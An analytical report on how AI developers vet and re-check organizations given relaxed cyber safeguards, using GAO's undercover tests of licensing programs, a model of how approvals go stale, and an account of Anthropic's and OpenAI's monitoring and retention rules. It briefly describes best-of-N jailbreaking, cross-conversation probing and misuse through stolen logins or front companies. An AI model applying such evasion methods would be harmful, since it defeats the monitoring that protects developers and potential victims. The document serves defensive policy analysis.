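The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US government programs for Congress, has repeatedly used undercover staff to test the controls on radioactive materials. Hospitals and construction companies use these materials routinely, but a terrorist could combine them with explosives to make a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers in some states and has handed that job to state regulators in the others.

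For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), investigators incorporated two firms that existed only on paper. In February 2007 they sent almost identical applications to NRC and to a state regulator. An NRC examiner phoned nine days later to ask for corrections, including a promise that the firm would return its machines to its office between jobs. The firm had no office, but the investigators faxed the promise. The license came in the mail about four weeks after they applied. NRC had given its examiners 12 screening steps, such as searching for the applicant online, but an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip them.

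GAO withdrew its application in Maryland because the state regulator's examiners wanted to visit the firm's office before deciding. Maryland officials described the visit as part of a seven-month process, according to PBS News Hour (2007).

The investigators then altered the NRC license to remove its quantity limit, and two suppliers agreed to sell them enough material to count as dangerous under international guidelines. NRC suspended its licensing program on June 1. According to GAO, NRC issued new guidance on June 12 that generally required a site visit or a face-to-face meeting before it granted a new license.

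GAO tried again in the first half of 2015, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. By then NRC was telling regulators to visit every applicant they did not know and to stop presuming good faith. The investigators invented three firms and rented an empty unit for each. They did nothing to make the units look like working businesses, because they expected a careful visitor to notice. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes what happened at each firm:

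- One regulator asked detailed questions about the firm's history and wanted documents, such as a state business license, that the investigators could not produce. The day after the visit, officials got in touch because they could not confirm the work history of the firm's radiation safety officer, which GAO had made up. They closed the application.
- Another regulator wanted to "see everything that is in place right before you go into business". It asked for a secure storage container on site, accurate drawings and a description of the security measures, and would not issue a license without them.
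- At the remaining firm, the official accepted promises that the firm would build its facilities and hire qualified staff later, and handed over the license at the end of the visit.

The regulator that issued the license had the longest and most detailed application form of the three, and NRC had rated its performance satisfactory in every area at its latest review. The regulator that required a finished site had recently been under extra NRC oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. Neither a detailed form nor a good NRC rating predicted which regulator would detect the fake applicant.

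The investigators again altered the license and used it to get two vendors to commit to sales that together reached a more dangerous category than in 2007. NRC responded with training on the visits and asked regulators to assess their own practice.

For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators showed vendors forged licenses instead of applying for real ones. Two American vendors shipped the radioactive material, which GAO refused on delivery so that it would be returned. A third purchase failed because a foreign vendor asked the state regulator whether the license was genuine. NRC staff had proposed a rule requiring sellers to check licenses, but the commissioners could not agree on it in March 2024, according to GAO's *Open Priority Recommendations* (2025). As of June 2026, NRC still had not added the security features that GAO wanted on licenses, according to GAO's *Priority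 Open Recommendations* (2026).

### A law enforcement agency that did not exist

GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) describes a test of a program through which the Defense Logistics Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, gives surplus equipment to law enforcement agencies. In late 2016, GAO investigators applied on behalf of an invented federal agency, making up its name, staff size and address and building it a website. Program staff emailed to ask for corrections and to confirm the law that authorized the agency. The investigators sent back an invented provision of the US Code, which a reviewer could have exposed with a quick search because the real code is public. Staff approved the agency early in 2017 without phoning or visiting it.

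Less than a week after the investigators requested equipment, the program approved more than 100 items worth about $1.2 million. They included night-vision goggles, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs, some of which a buyer could have made lethal with parts sold to the public. An investigator collected everything from three warehouses. Staff at two of them did not check the investigator's ID, and staff at one handed over 51 infrared devices when the paperwork listed 48.

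As an early fix, the Defense Logistics Agency had applicants sign a statement that they were legitimate law enforcement agencies, which GAO's invented agency could also have signed. Later fixes were stronger. Staff visited 13 participating federal agencies in April 2017. From November, each federal agency had to sign an agreement with the program and have a senior executive appoint a coordinator in writing. The Defense Logistics Agency's inspector general ran seven probes over the following winter to test the changes and judged them effective, according to GAO.

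### What separated the refusals from the approvals

GAO made six applications in these tests, leaving out the 2022 purchases, and three of them succeeded.

| Fake applicant | Scrutiny before the decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Firm applying to NRC, 2007 | Phone call, fax and mail | Licensed in about four weeks |
| Firm applying to Maryland, 2007 | Officials announced a visit | GAO withdrew |
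| Firm in an empty unit, 2015 | Visit, detailed questions, check of work history | Refused |
| Firm in an empty unit, 2015 | Visit, demand for a finished site | No license |
| Firm in an empty unit, 2015 | Visit, promises accepted | Licensed on the spot |
| Federal agency, 2016–17 | Email only | Approved |

Both applicants that dealt with reviewers only remotely passed, compared with one of the four that received a visit. Visits helped because officials could ask for things that a real business has and a fake one lacks. One official did not ask for any and learned nothing from the visit. The check of the safety officer's work history worked without a visit because officials checked the claim themselves instead of asking the applicant to repeat it.

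The samples are very small, so one approval in three visits is consistent with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 1% to 90%. GAO also designed its 2015 firms to fail, and a fraudster willing to furnish the unit and buy a storage container would have had a better chance of approval. The tests give good reason to prefer a probing visit to an exchange of emails, but they don't establish a failure rate for other programs.

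### How far the results carry over to AI access

The headline figure from *Global Shell Games* mostly doesn't apply to AI developers, because they normally ask for ID and many company-formation agents never did. GAO's results are more relevant because they concern fitness. The 2007 firms were incorporated, but NRC wrongly believed they were operating businesses. AI developers' lighter tiers rely on similar paperwork, and the surplus program accepted much the same paperwork from an agency that did not exist.

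Anthropic asks more of applicants for Red Team Access, and some of those requirements would have stopped GAO's firms as they stood. The 2007 firm was only a few months old when it applied, so it would have failed the one-year rule for small testing firms. An attacker could get around that rule by buying an older shelf company or by waiting. GAO began setting up the shell companies for its last test in 2020 and received the material in November 2021 and March 2022, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* and GAO's photographs, though the pandemic accounts for some of the delay.

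Developers are at a disadvantage because they vet many applicants quickly. Maryland estimated seven months for its review and the NRC took four weeks, but Anthropic aims for two days in its lowest tier and two weeks in the next. The surplus program served about 8,600 agencies over 26 years, whereas OpenAI was expanding its program to thousands of users within ten weeks of launch. Nobody can visit applicants at that pace. A visit would also reveal less about a security firm than about a firm that has to store radioactive material, because a security firm may have no office and needs little more than laptops.

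A developer could get the useful part of the visit without traveling. A reviewer could ask the two certified testers named in an application to talk through the redacted report on a video call. The reviewer could also phone the client reference using a number found independently, or ask a certification body whether it recognizes the person on the call. These checks would take an hour or two per applicant, which would fit into a two-week review of an organization that wants help writing exploits, but probably not into a two-day review of one that wants help analyzing malware.

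Developers have a large advantage over the agencies that GAO tested, because they can usually watch how a customer uses a model and can switch off access. The Defense Logistics Agency could not see what happened to the goggles once the investigator drove away with them, and NRC did not track the quantities of material that GAO was buying. Access to a model is also through an account that the developer controls, so a customer has no paper license to alter. A developer that notices misuse can therefore end a mistaken approval sooner, but an attacker keeps any exploit the model has already written.

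None of these tests shows how many approved organizations are fake, since that depends on how many fakes apply. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 organizations apply and 100 of them are fake. If reviewers approve a third of the fakes and 90% of the honest applicants, they approve 33 fakes and 8,910 honest organizations, so about 4 in every 1,000 approved organizations are fake. But a determined attacker can apply repeatedly. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of approval and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 87%. An attacker can't choose among thousands of developers, as a launderer can among company-formation agents, but can return to the same two with new companies and new people. Reviewers would reduce the attacker's chances by comparing applications for shared addresses, documents or phrasing, because the attempts would then be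 less independent.

A developer could measure its own pass rate as the Defense Logistics Agency's inspector general did, by having someone outside the review team submit invented firms at each tier. Either company may already do this privately. The test would require some incorporation fees and a few weeks' work, and a published pass rate would be more useful to outsiders than any of the estimates above.

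## How an approval goes out of date: a worked model

A developer can end up with an unsuitable partner in two ways. Reviewers may approve an organization they should have rejected, as the NRC did when it licensed a firm that existed only on paper. Or the partner may deserve its approval and later become unsuitable. A better application process reduces only the first kind of failure.

A small model helps compare the two problems. Its rates are illustrative guesses, because nobody has published real ones for AI access programs. It has 200 partners, roughly as many as Anthropic's Project Glasswing had after its June 2026 expansion. A partner counts as unsuitable if the developer would refuse it today, knowing all the facts. That includes both a criminal front company and a real hospital that has stopped using multi-factor authentication.

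| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of applicants who are unsuitable | 2% |
| s | Share of unsuitable applicants that the check rejects | 80% |
| f | Share of suitable applicants that the check wrongly rejects | 10% |
| r | Rate at which approved partners become unsuitable | 5% a year |
| t | Years since approval, with no review in between | varies |
| T | Time between full reviews | 1 year |
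| q | Share of changes that partners report | 60% |
| d | Time between a change and the report | 7 days |

### Errors on the day

The calculation works like the earlier one for fake applicants. Of 1,000 applicants, the check approves 4 of the 20 unsuitable ones and 882 of the 980 suitable ones, so 4 of its 886 approvals are mistakes. That is about 0.45%, or roughly one partner in 200. In symbols:

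unsuitable share on the day = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction is the unsuitable applicants who were approved, and the bottom is everyone who was approved.

The answer depends mostly on p, the share of applicants who are unsuitable, and s, the share of those the check catches. If the check caught only half of the unsuitable applicants, about 2 in 200 partners would be unsuitable. If 10% of applicants were unsuitable instead of 2%, about 5 in 200 partners would be. Anthropic's p has probably risen since it began taking applications through a portal.

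Wrongful rejections hardly affect the result. If reviewers approved every suitable applicant, the unsuitable share would fall only from 0.45% to 0.41%. But wrongful rejections matter a great deal to the applicants, and in this example the check turns away 98 suitable organizations to keep out 16 unsuitable ones.

### Changes after approval

Now suppose that every approved partner has the same small chance of becoming unsuitable each day, and that this amounts to a rate of 5% a year. After one year about 95% of the partners still qualify. After two years, about 95% of that 95% do. Doing the same calculation in ever smaller steps of time gives an exponential curve, where e is about 2.718:

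share no longer qualifying after t years = 1 − e^(−rt)

| Time without a review | Share no longer qualifying | Partners out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5% | 5 |
| 1 year | 4.9% | 10 |
| 2 years | 9.5% | 19 |
| 3 years | 13.9% | 28 |
| 5 years | 22.1% | 44 |

At these rates, later changes would make as many partners unsuitable within about 33 days as the reviewers approved by mistake. After three years, about 29 of the 200 partners would be unsuitable for one reason or the other. A perfect first check would bring that down to 28.

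The balance is different if the first check is poor and many applicants are unsuitable. With p at 10% and s at 50%, about 12 of the 200 would be unsuitable from the start, and it would take more than a year for later changes to make as many others unsuitable. A developer in that position should fix its application process first.

No AI access program is old enough for the three-year row to apply. If the 5% rate were right, about five of the 200 Glasswing partners would have become unsuitable by early December 2026.

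Suppose the developer reviews each partner once a year and catches every change, and the partner then fixes the problem or loses access. The unsuitable share is zero just after a review and nearly 5% just before the next one. The average is about halfway between:

average share under regular review ≈ rT/2

If r is 5% and T is one year, this is 2.5%, or 5 partners in 200. The exact expression, 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT), gives 2.46%.

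Safety engineers use the same arithmetic for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, which can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, treat approximations of this kind as valid only when the failure rate multiplied by the test interval is below 0.1. In this model the product is 0.05.

They also divide faults into those that the equipment detects immediately, those that a periodic test finds, and those that no test finds. In one of their examples, engineers test a single device about every six months for eight years. Only 5% of its dangerous faults are the kind no test finds, but by their formula these account for nearly two-thirds of the average chance that the device will fail when needed. This is because they accumulate for the full eight years, while the faults a test can find are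 cleared each time engineers test the device.

A yearly review of partners could have the same problem. Suppose a fifth of all changes are of a kind that reviewers never look for, such as a new owner behind the same registration number. The average over the first three years would then be 7 unsuitable partners instead of 5, and it would keep growing. Missing a change that reviewers do look for is less serious, because they have another chance to notice it a year later.

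### Changes that partners report

A developer doesn't have to wait for the yearly review if partners tell it about changes. Suppose partners report 60% of changes, each after seven days, and the developer acts at once. The other 40% stay hidden until the next review, which is six months away on average. The average unsuitable share is then:

r[qd + (1 − q)T/2]

Seven days is 0.019 of a year, so the calculation is 5% × (0.6 × 0.019 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 1.06%. That is about 2 partners in 200, compared with 5 under yearly review alone.

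Unreported changes account for almost all of what remains. Cutting the reporting delay from seven days to one would barely lower the average, whereas persuading partners to report 80% of changes would roughly halve it. Reviewing every six months would do about as well. Reviews would still be needed even with better reporting, because without them the unreported changes would accumulate to about 12 partners in 200 after three years.

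The 60% figure may be generous, since a partner can only report what it knows. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigates break-ins for clients, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that the median intruder in its 2025 cases had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days the year before. Of the victims, 52% found the first evidence themselves, 34% were told by outsiders, and 14% were told by the attackers. A conscientious partner that takes 14 days to discover a breach and 7 more to report it has a three-week delay.

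Even that is probably optimistic. The formula requires the mean delay, which is longer than the median if a few intruders stay for many months, as Mandiant says some espionage groups aim to do. Mandiant's cases also leave out break-ins that nobody has discovered.

A partner that knows about a change may still not report it. Something similar happens with website certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the real holder of a domain name. A certificate can remain valid after the holder's registration of the name ends, and *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) tracked certificates that did. In 8 cases out of 9, nobody revoked the certificate before it expired. Servers went on presenting about a third of these certificates for 60 days or more. If AI partners reported changes as rarely, with q at one in nine, the average would be about 4.5 unsuitable partners in 200, hardly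 better than with no reporting.

The comparison is loose, because someone who has let a domain name lapse has little reason to care about its certificate, while an AI partner has a contract to honor. But the certificates did expire, whereas Anthropic gives no renewal date for approvals in its published rules for the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic does limit API keys to seven days, so a thief who copies one at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, even if nobody notices the theft. The limit doesn't help if the thief controls the computer that receives the new key.

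### Misuse that takes days

With an average of 2 unsuitable partners in 200, at least one partner would be unsuitable about seven days out of eight if the developer spreads its reviews evenly through the year. Adding partners increases the risk, because an attacker needs only one of them. Most unsuitable partners would not be attackers, though, and the model counts a lapsed security control the same as a hostile takeover.

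The average also leaves out how fast someone can do damage. Suppose misuse takes a week. A yearly review has about a 1 in 50 chance of falling in the week after a given change. The developer would have to review every partner every two weeks to have an even chance of interrupting the misuse, which means 5,200 full reviews a year instead of 200. Reporting delays also matter much more than they did for the average, because a report that arrives after a day may come in time, but one that arrives after seven days comes too late.

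Nuclear inspectors plan around this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For each type of material, its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) estimates a conversion time, meaning how long a country that had prepared everything else would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
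|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* restates the agency's principle that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The agency may accept a longer detection time in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

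An AI developer could set a review interval for each access tier in the same way, by asking how long a person with that access would need to cause serious harm. For tiers that allow exploit development, that is probably days or less, since an exploit is ready to use once the model has written it. No schedule of full reviews can be frequent enough to catch misuse that fast. Reviews can still limit how many partners are unsuitable at any one time, but catching fast misuse depends on monitoring how partners use the model.

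### Data that would replace the guesses

Developers could estimate most of these rates from records they probably already keep.

| Rate | Data that would supply it |
|---|---|
| s | Results of covert test applications |
| f | Rejected applicants that later win approval with better evidence |
| p | The overall rejection rate, combined with s and f |
| r | Changes found at full reviews or reported earlier, with the date of each approval |
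| q | Reported changes as a share of all known changes |
| d | Dates of each change and each report |

Some of these estimates would be unreliable. In the example, the check rejects 11.4% of all applicants. A developer that knew s and f exactly could calculate from that figure that p is 2%. If it believed f was 9% when it was 10%, it would calculate a p of 3.4%. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which would help it estimate f, but imperfectly, because some honest applicants give up and some dishonest ones come back with better forgeries.

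The estimate of r would also be rough at first. With 200 partners and a true rate of 5%, a developer would expect about 10 changes in the first year, but could see as few as 4 or as many as 17. A random audit would help find unreported changes, but it would have to be fairly large. If 10 of the 200 partners were unsuitable, an audit of 50 would still miss all of them about one time in 20.

Security data from outside AI gives a starting point for estimating how much breaches contribute to r. The *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* from Cyentia, a research firm that analyzes records of security incidents, puts a typical organization's yearly chance of a significant incident at over 9%, up from about 2.5% in 2008. Many incidents would not affect a partner's fitness for AI access. If half of all significant incidents did, breaches would bring r to nearly 5%, before counting any acquisitions,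 staff changes or lapsed controls.

Using a single rate for all partners is a simplification. Cyentia also found that the largest corporations have 620 times as many incidents per company as smaller businesses. Large companies' incidents probably reach the public record more often, but these companies also have more systems to attack, so a program whose partners include Apple and Microsoft should expect more breaches than it would at the typical rate.

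When partners become unsuitable at different rates, a developer can reduce the average number of unsuitable partners without doing more reviews. Suppose half the partners become unsuitable at 1% a year and the other half at 9%. Reviewing everyone yearly takes 200 reviews and leaves an average of 5 unsuitable partners. The developer could instead review the riskier half every eight months and the safer half every two years. That also takes 200 reviews a year, but it leaves an average of 4. The best review frequency is proportional to the square root of the rate, so partners that become unsuitable at nine times the rate need reviews three times as often.

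*When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023) takes a more elaborate approach to drug factories, whose quality declines unpredictably between inspections. At each point, the method compares the value of inspecting a factory now with the value of waiting one more period, accounting for what inspectors might find and the harm a sudden disruption would cause. A developer could do the same and review a partner earlier when the partner's circumstances make a change more likely.

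### Fixed dates or surprise reviews

In the model, r is fixed, but how carefully a partner behaves may depend on when it expects a review. A partner that knows the date can behave more carefully the week before, then become less careful afterward.

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) worked out when a regulator should inspect firms if it wants them to keep up their quality and also wants to know which ones have. Inspections are costly, and firms care about the results because the regulator makes them public. If the regulator mainly wants the information, it should inspect on fixed dates. If it mainly wants firms to make an effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. When both goals matter, the best policy is to leave a firm alone for a set period after each inspection, then inspect some firms as soon as that period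 ends and the rest at random times afterwards.

In the small model, if reviews come at random but average one a year, a change waits a year on average for the next review, because some gaps are very long. The average number of unsuitable partners rises from 5 to about 10. Random timing is worth that increase only if it makes partners noticeably more careful. It might do so for background checks or device management, which a partner can neglect and then fix before a known date. It would do little about an acquisition, which a partner can't undo before a review. A developer could therefore check ownership on a schedule and test security controls without notice.

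A secret review date can also become predictable. *Midterm Review* (2026) analyzes a contract with a single review, whose date the organization paying for the work can draw at random and keep secret. At least one optimal contract of this kind needs no more than two possible dates. If there are two and the first passes without a review, the contractor knows exactly when the review will come and can adjust its effort accordingly.

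*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) adds self-reporting. In their model, a firm can fall out of compliance despite its best efforts, and only the firm sees this immediately. The regulator can get full effort and honest reports by charging lower penalties for early disclosure and continuing to inspect firms that report no problems. In equilibrium, these inspections never find anything the regulator didn't already know, but without them firms would have no reason to be honest. If the regulator can't commit in advance to a random schedule, fixed dates work best, because firms notice as soon as it skips an inspection. The paper's example of relying too much on self-reporting is the Boeing 737 MAX. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work, and two crashes killed 346 people.

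OpenAI's contract requires partners to report material changes, but they risk little by staying silent if nobody is likely to find out. The share of changes that partners report, q, therefore probably depends on how often the developer reviews them. If a developer stopped its yearly reviews because reporting seemed to be working, q could fall well below 60%. A partner that expects to lose all access the day it reports a breach also has a reason to delay the report and try to fix the problem quietly. A developer that wants early reports may therefore have to promise milder treatment to partners that come forward.

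## What is checked after approval

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep checking organizations after approving them. Their software tests some security settings continuously and scans users' requests to the models, and OpenAI's contract requires partners to report certain changes. But neither company publishes an expiry date for approvals or a schedule for reviewing organizations' evidence again.

### Settings that software enforces

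When Anthropic approves an organization, it gives the organization a "grant", which an administrator usually has to assign to a workspace before anyone can use it. Anthropic applies the program only to API traffic from workspaces that meet its requirements. The administrator can open a panel that lists those requirements, flags any that the workspace fails and explains how to fix them.

If an administrator changes a setting and an approved workspace no longer meets one of the conditions, the workspace becomes inactive and its users lose the program's access. Once the administrator corrects the setting, the workspace can become active again without the organization reapplying. Neither step requires anyone at Anthropic to notice the change or make a decision.

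In Defense Access, a workspace becomes inactive if it allows API keys that last longer than seven days. From December 15, 2026, allowing any API key will make it inactive, as is already the case in the two higher tiers. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a customer's server proves its identity and receives a temporary token. These tokens typically last about an hour, so a thief who copies one has much less time to use it than with a seven-day key.

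An applicant for Red Team Access attests that it replaces its keys every seven days, but the software is stricter and keeps the workspace inactive until an administrator turns the keys off.

Software also enforces the user limits, such as 75 in Red Team Access. Every administrator of the account counts toward the limit, including those who never use the model. A firm with 70 testers and five administrators is therefore at the limit. If it makes its finance manager an administrator, the count reaches 76 and every workspace loses access to the program until the firm removes someone. The penalty is harsh for a clerical mistake, but it keeps firms from ignoring the limit for long.

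The software counts users but does not identify them. If 20 testers leave and 20 new people take their seats, the count stays the same. Anthropic then depends on the administrator to have run the background checks and limited access to the team named in the application.

For some customers, approval extends to users and accounts added later. Approval on Anthropic's Team plan covers every user, so a new salesperson gets the relaxed safeguards on the first day at work. An organization that uses Claude through a cloud provider can link another cloud account after approval without a new application. Its administrator runs a command to prove control of the account, and Anthropic learns nothing more about what the account is for.

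OpenAI leaves its relaxed safeguards off until the customer turns them on, and only certain administrators can do so. Its strongest published condition is that GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved network addresses. This blocks someone who steals a key and uses it from home, but an intruder inside the customer's network can still get through.

The list covers only API access, and OpenAI may make exceptions. Staff can also use the model by signing in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through an approved workspace. There, the customer's single sign-on is the main safeguard against outsiders. OpenAI does not publish how often it rechecks the security setup it verified before granting access.

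In the model above, a lapse that nobody reported stayed hidden for six months on average under yearly reviews. Software can catch a forbidden key or an extra seat almost at once without taking reviewers' time, but only in settings inside the developer's own product. The developer cannot see the customer's systems, so it cannot check whether the tester's laptop has malware protection.

### Monitoring how partners use the models

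Monitoring matters more for approved users because filters stop fewer of their requests. Anthropic tested this by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated hacking challenges, with five attempts at each, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports:

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
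| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

For work that the filters let through, Anthropic's best chance of noticing misuse is to look at the record of what users did.

Anthropic has kept such records for its most capable models since June 9, 2026. The rule covers Mythos and Fable and, in the Cyber Verification Program, the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

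Keeping these records helps because some attacks are invisible in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Each variation looks like an odd question on its own, so the attack is recognizable only from the series. Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, gave reporters another example, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and what security tools can detect in a later one.

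By default, nobody at Anthropic can read a customer's stored conversations. Automated systems check them, and if the systems flag something, a small group of approved staff can open the conversation. Anthropic logs each time this happens, and the reviewers cannot alter the log.

Monitoring is also the main defense against a stolen login. A thief who signs in as an approved tester from the tester's own computer satisfies every condition in the Console. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse the company has seen involved enterprise customers' stolen credentials, and that such theft is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behavior. A tester who normally works on one product and suddenly asks about dozens of unrelated companies would warrant a phone call.

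Thirty days of records would cover all of the median intrusion in Mandiant's data, but not one that lasts for months. If a partner discovers an intruder after 90 days, Anthropic will have deleted its records of the first 60 days, except for anything its systems flagged at the time.

Neither monitoring software nor a human reviewer can tell from the prompts whether a target's owner gave permission, unless the target is recognizable.

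### The dispute over zero data retention

Anthropic at first excluded customers with zero data retention from the Cyber Verification Program, according to its April 2026 application form, *Cyber Use Case*. The June rule on Mythos and Fable then applied far beyond security teams. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company retain and review records from these models despite any earlier promise of zero retention.

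In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. It called the rule essential for catching attacks that span several requests. A week later, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to find such attacks without keeping customers' data.

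Customers in regulated industries objected because rules restrict who may read some of their data, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among those allowed. This data includes law firms' privileged documents, banks' market-moving information, and drug companies' safety reports. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may also have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* added a concern about governments, arguing that safety monitoring now exists alongside "potential government visibility". Once a record exists, a court or an agency can demand it. Anthropic's assurances about staff access and its promise not to train on enterprise data do not address this concern, because a legal order can override company policy.

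In September Anthropic offered a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Someone still has to store the data, but the customer can now do it, as The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* points out. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is less accurate in presenting the change as the end of the retention rule. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems scan them there. Anthropic charges nothing, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

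OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, works in a similar way. The records stay with the customer, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The two designs seem to differ in who learns about a problem:

| | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | Customer, if it chooses this option | Customer, or OpenAI with customer-held keys |
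| What the customer receives | Flags, for its own staff to review | Full alerts |
| What the developer receives | Not stated in the announcement | Category and severity of the alert |
| Who can read the content | Customer's staff; no Anthropic review required | Customer's staff, unless the customer shares it |

Sending the flags to the customer makes sense when an outsider has stolen an employee's login. The customer's security team can ask the employee about it, which Anthropic's reviewers could not easily do. But if the customer is a front company, or the person misusing the model runs the customer's security team, the flags go to whoever is responsible for the misuse.

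OpenAI's design reduces that problem. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company can use the limited signal to decide whether to act against an account, and the customer can then share more information to appeal. Because OpenAI gives up access to the content, it will sometimes have to decide on very little evidence, and may suspend an honest customer or trust a dishonest one. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for banks and hospitals, whose identity is not in doubt. A developer has good reason to insist on reading flagged conversations itself when the customer is a small firm with Red Team Access that nobody had heard of a year ago.

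Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was not yet generally available at the start of December, so Anthropic was relying on a temporary exemption. Organizations that already had an exemption for Fable or Mythos could also use the Cyber Verification Program with zero retention, but only for work on their own systems. The filters that remain in their tier still act on each request as it arrives. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company can withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

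A testing firm cannot rely on the exemption when it works for clients. The hypothetical eight-person firm would have to let Anthropic store prompts that describe its clients' weaknesses, perhaps before the clients have fixed them. Clients could reasonably want to know this before signing.

Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud customers can use models from several developers, does not yet support human review of automated flags. Anthropic requires that review by default, so on Bedrock it offers the program only to organizations it has exempted from record retention. Anthropic presumably knows those organizations well, but the restriction excludes ordinary applicants that are willing to have their records reviewed. Those are the customers Anthropic could monitor most closely on other platforms.

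On Google's cloud platform, the customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. On Microsoft's, the setting covers a whole subscription, so a customer that wants zero retention for its other work needs a separate subscription for Mythos. These are minor administrative tasks, but each adds a setting that someone can get wrong.

An organization with zero data retention doesn't lose it by joining Daybreak, because OpenAI keeps retention separate from approval. OpenAI generally requires Private Safety Processing for projects with zero retention that use GPT-6 Cyber. Without it, OpenAI's automated systems would assess each interaction on its own and could miss the patterns that Houze described.

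### Changes that partners have to report

OpenAI's intake contract of August 2026 contains two duties to report. The one covering answers on the intake form goes further than the promise to report material changes, because an organization also breaches the contract if it gives no written notice when "any information provided" has changed or is no longer complete. Read literally, that includes a new phone number for the contact person. The signatory also promises to write promptly on finding that an answer is wrong or out of date.

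The customer's other duty is to notify OpenAI immediately if it learns of or reasonably suspects unauthorized access to the approved credentials, meaning the organization's ID, its API keys and the accounts of its approved users. Unauthorized access includes use by the customer's own staff for a purpose that OpenAI did not approve.

A partner could suffer a serious breach and have nothing to report under either duty. Suppose intruders copy a company's payroll files and its security team finds no sign that they touched the OpenAI account. The credentials appear safe, and the details under the form's main headings (the organization's identity, contact, relationship with OpenAI and intended use) have not changed. Yet the break-in is good evidence that the company's security is worse than OpenAI assumed. A clause requiring notice of any significant intrusion, wherever it happened, would close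 this gap, but companies would resist it because they often want to limit who knows about a breach.

It is unclear whether new partners still accept the August wording. At the end of November, OpenAI's request form still required applicants to be willing to answer questions "prior to and following access". OpenAI's separate *Service terms*, updated on November 13, have no clause about Daybreak, so the special duties depend on the contract that each organization accepted. Even if OpenAI has changed the addendum, its general services agreement requires every business customer to provide accurate and current account information.

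Anthropic publishes less about what its partners must report. Its terms for schools require a customer to notify Anthropic promptly if the customer believes its account has been compromised. Its public guide to the Cyber Verification Program mentions no duty to report a change in the facts behind an approval, but the program terms that applicants accept in the application portal may contain one.

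An approved organization may have no obvious way to update its file. Anthropic's guide mentions reapplying only for organizations that Anthropic turned down or that applied from the wrong account. A firm whose two certified testers had both left could write to Anthropic, but the guide includes no instruction to do so.

### Repeat checks by people

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules for organizations set no expiry date for approval. The approval notice that Fintable received in September provides for "ongoing monitoring" but gives no end date. Anthropic reserves the right to review access if it sees activity that violates its policies, so the trigger is misuse, not the age of the evidence. OpenAI can demand new documents as a condition of continued access but does not commit to repeating its reviews. Either company may follow an internal schedule for repeat reviews or set one in a private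 contract.

Some requests lead to another review, such as those for a higher tier, a newer restricted model or permission to serve clients. A partner that does not ask for more can keep using what it has without being reviewed again.

Developers could let approvals expire when they retire old models. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, and has told customers with existing approval to move to the most capable security model available to them. It could collect new evidence from them at that point, but its onboarding guide lets an approved organization skip the intake form if its OpenAI contact says a new one is unnecessary. Anthropic had a similar opportunity when it moved Project Glasswing's members into its top tier, but it moved them without reapproving them.

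OpenAI does more repeat checking of individuals than of organizations. Since October 1, 2026, individuals with Daybreak Blue have had to keep at least one approved physical security key on their account and leave the Advanced Account Security setting on. OpenAI can check both. When a user registers a key, the key sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI uses to reject devices that do not qualify. The secret on the key must be impossible to copy to another device.

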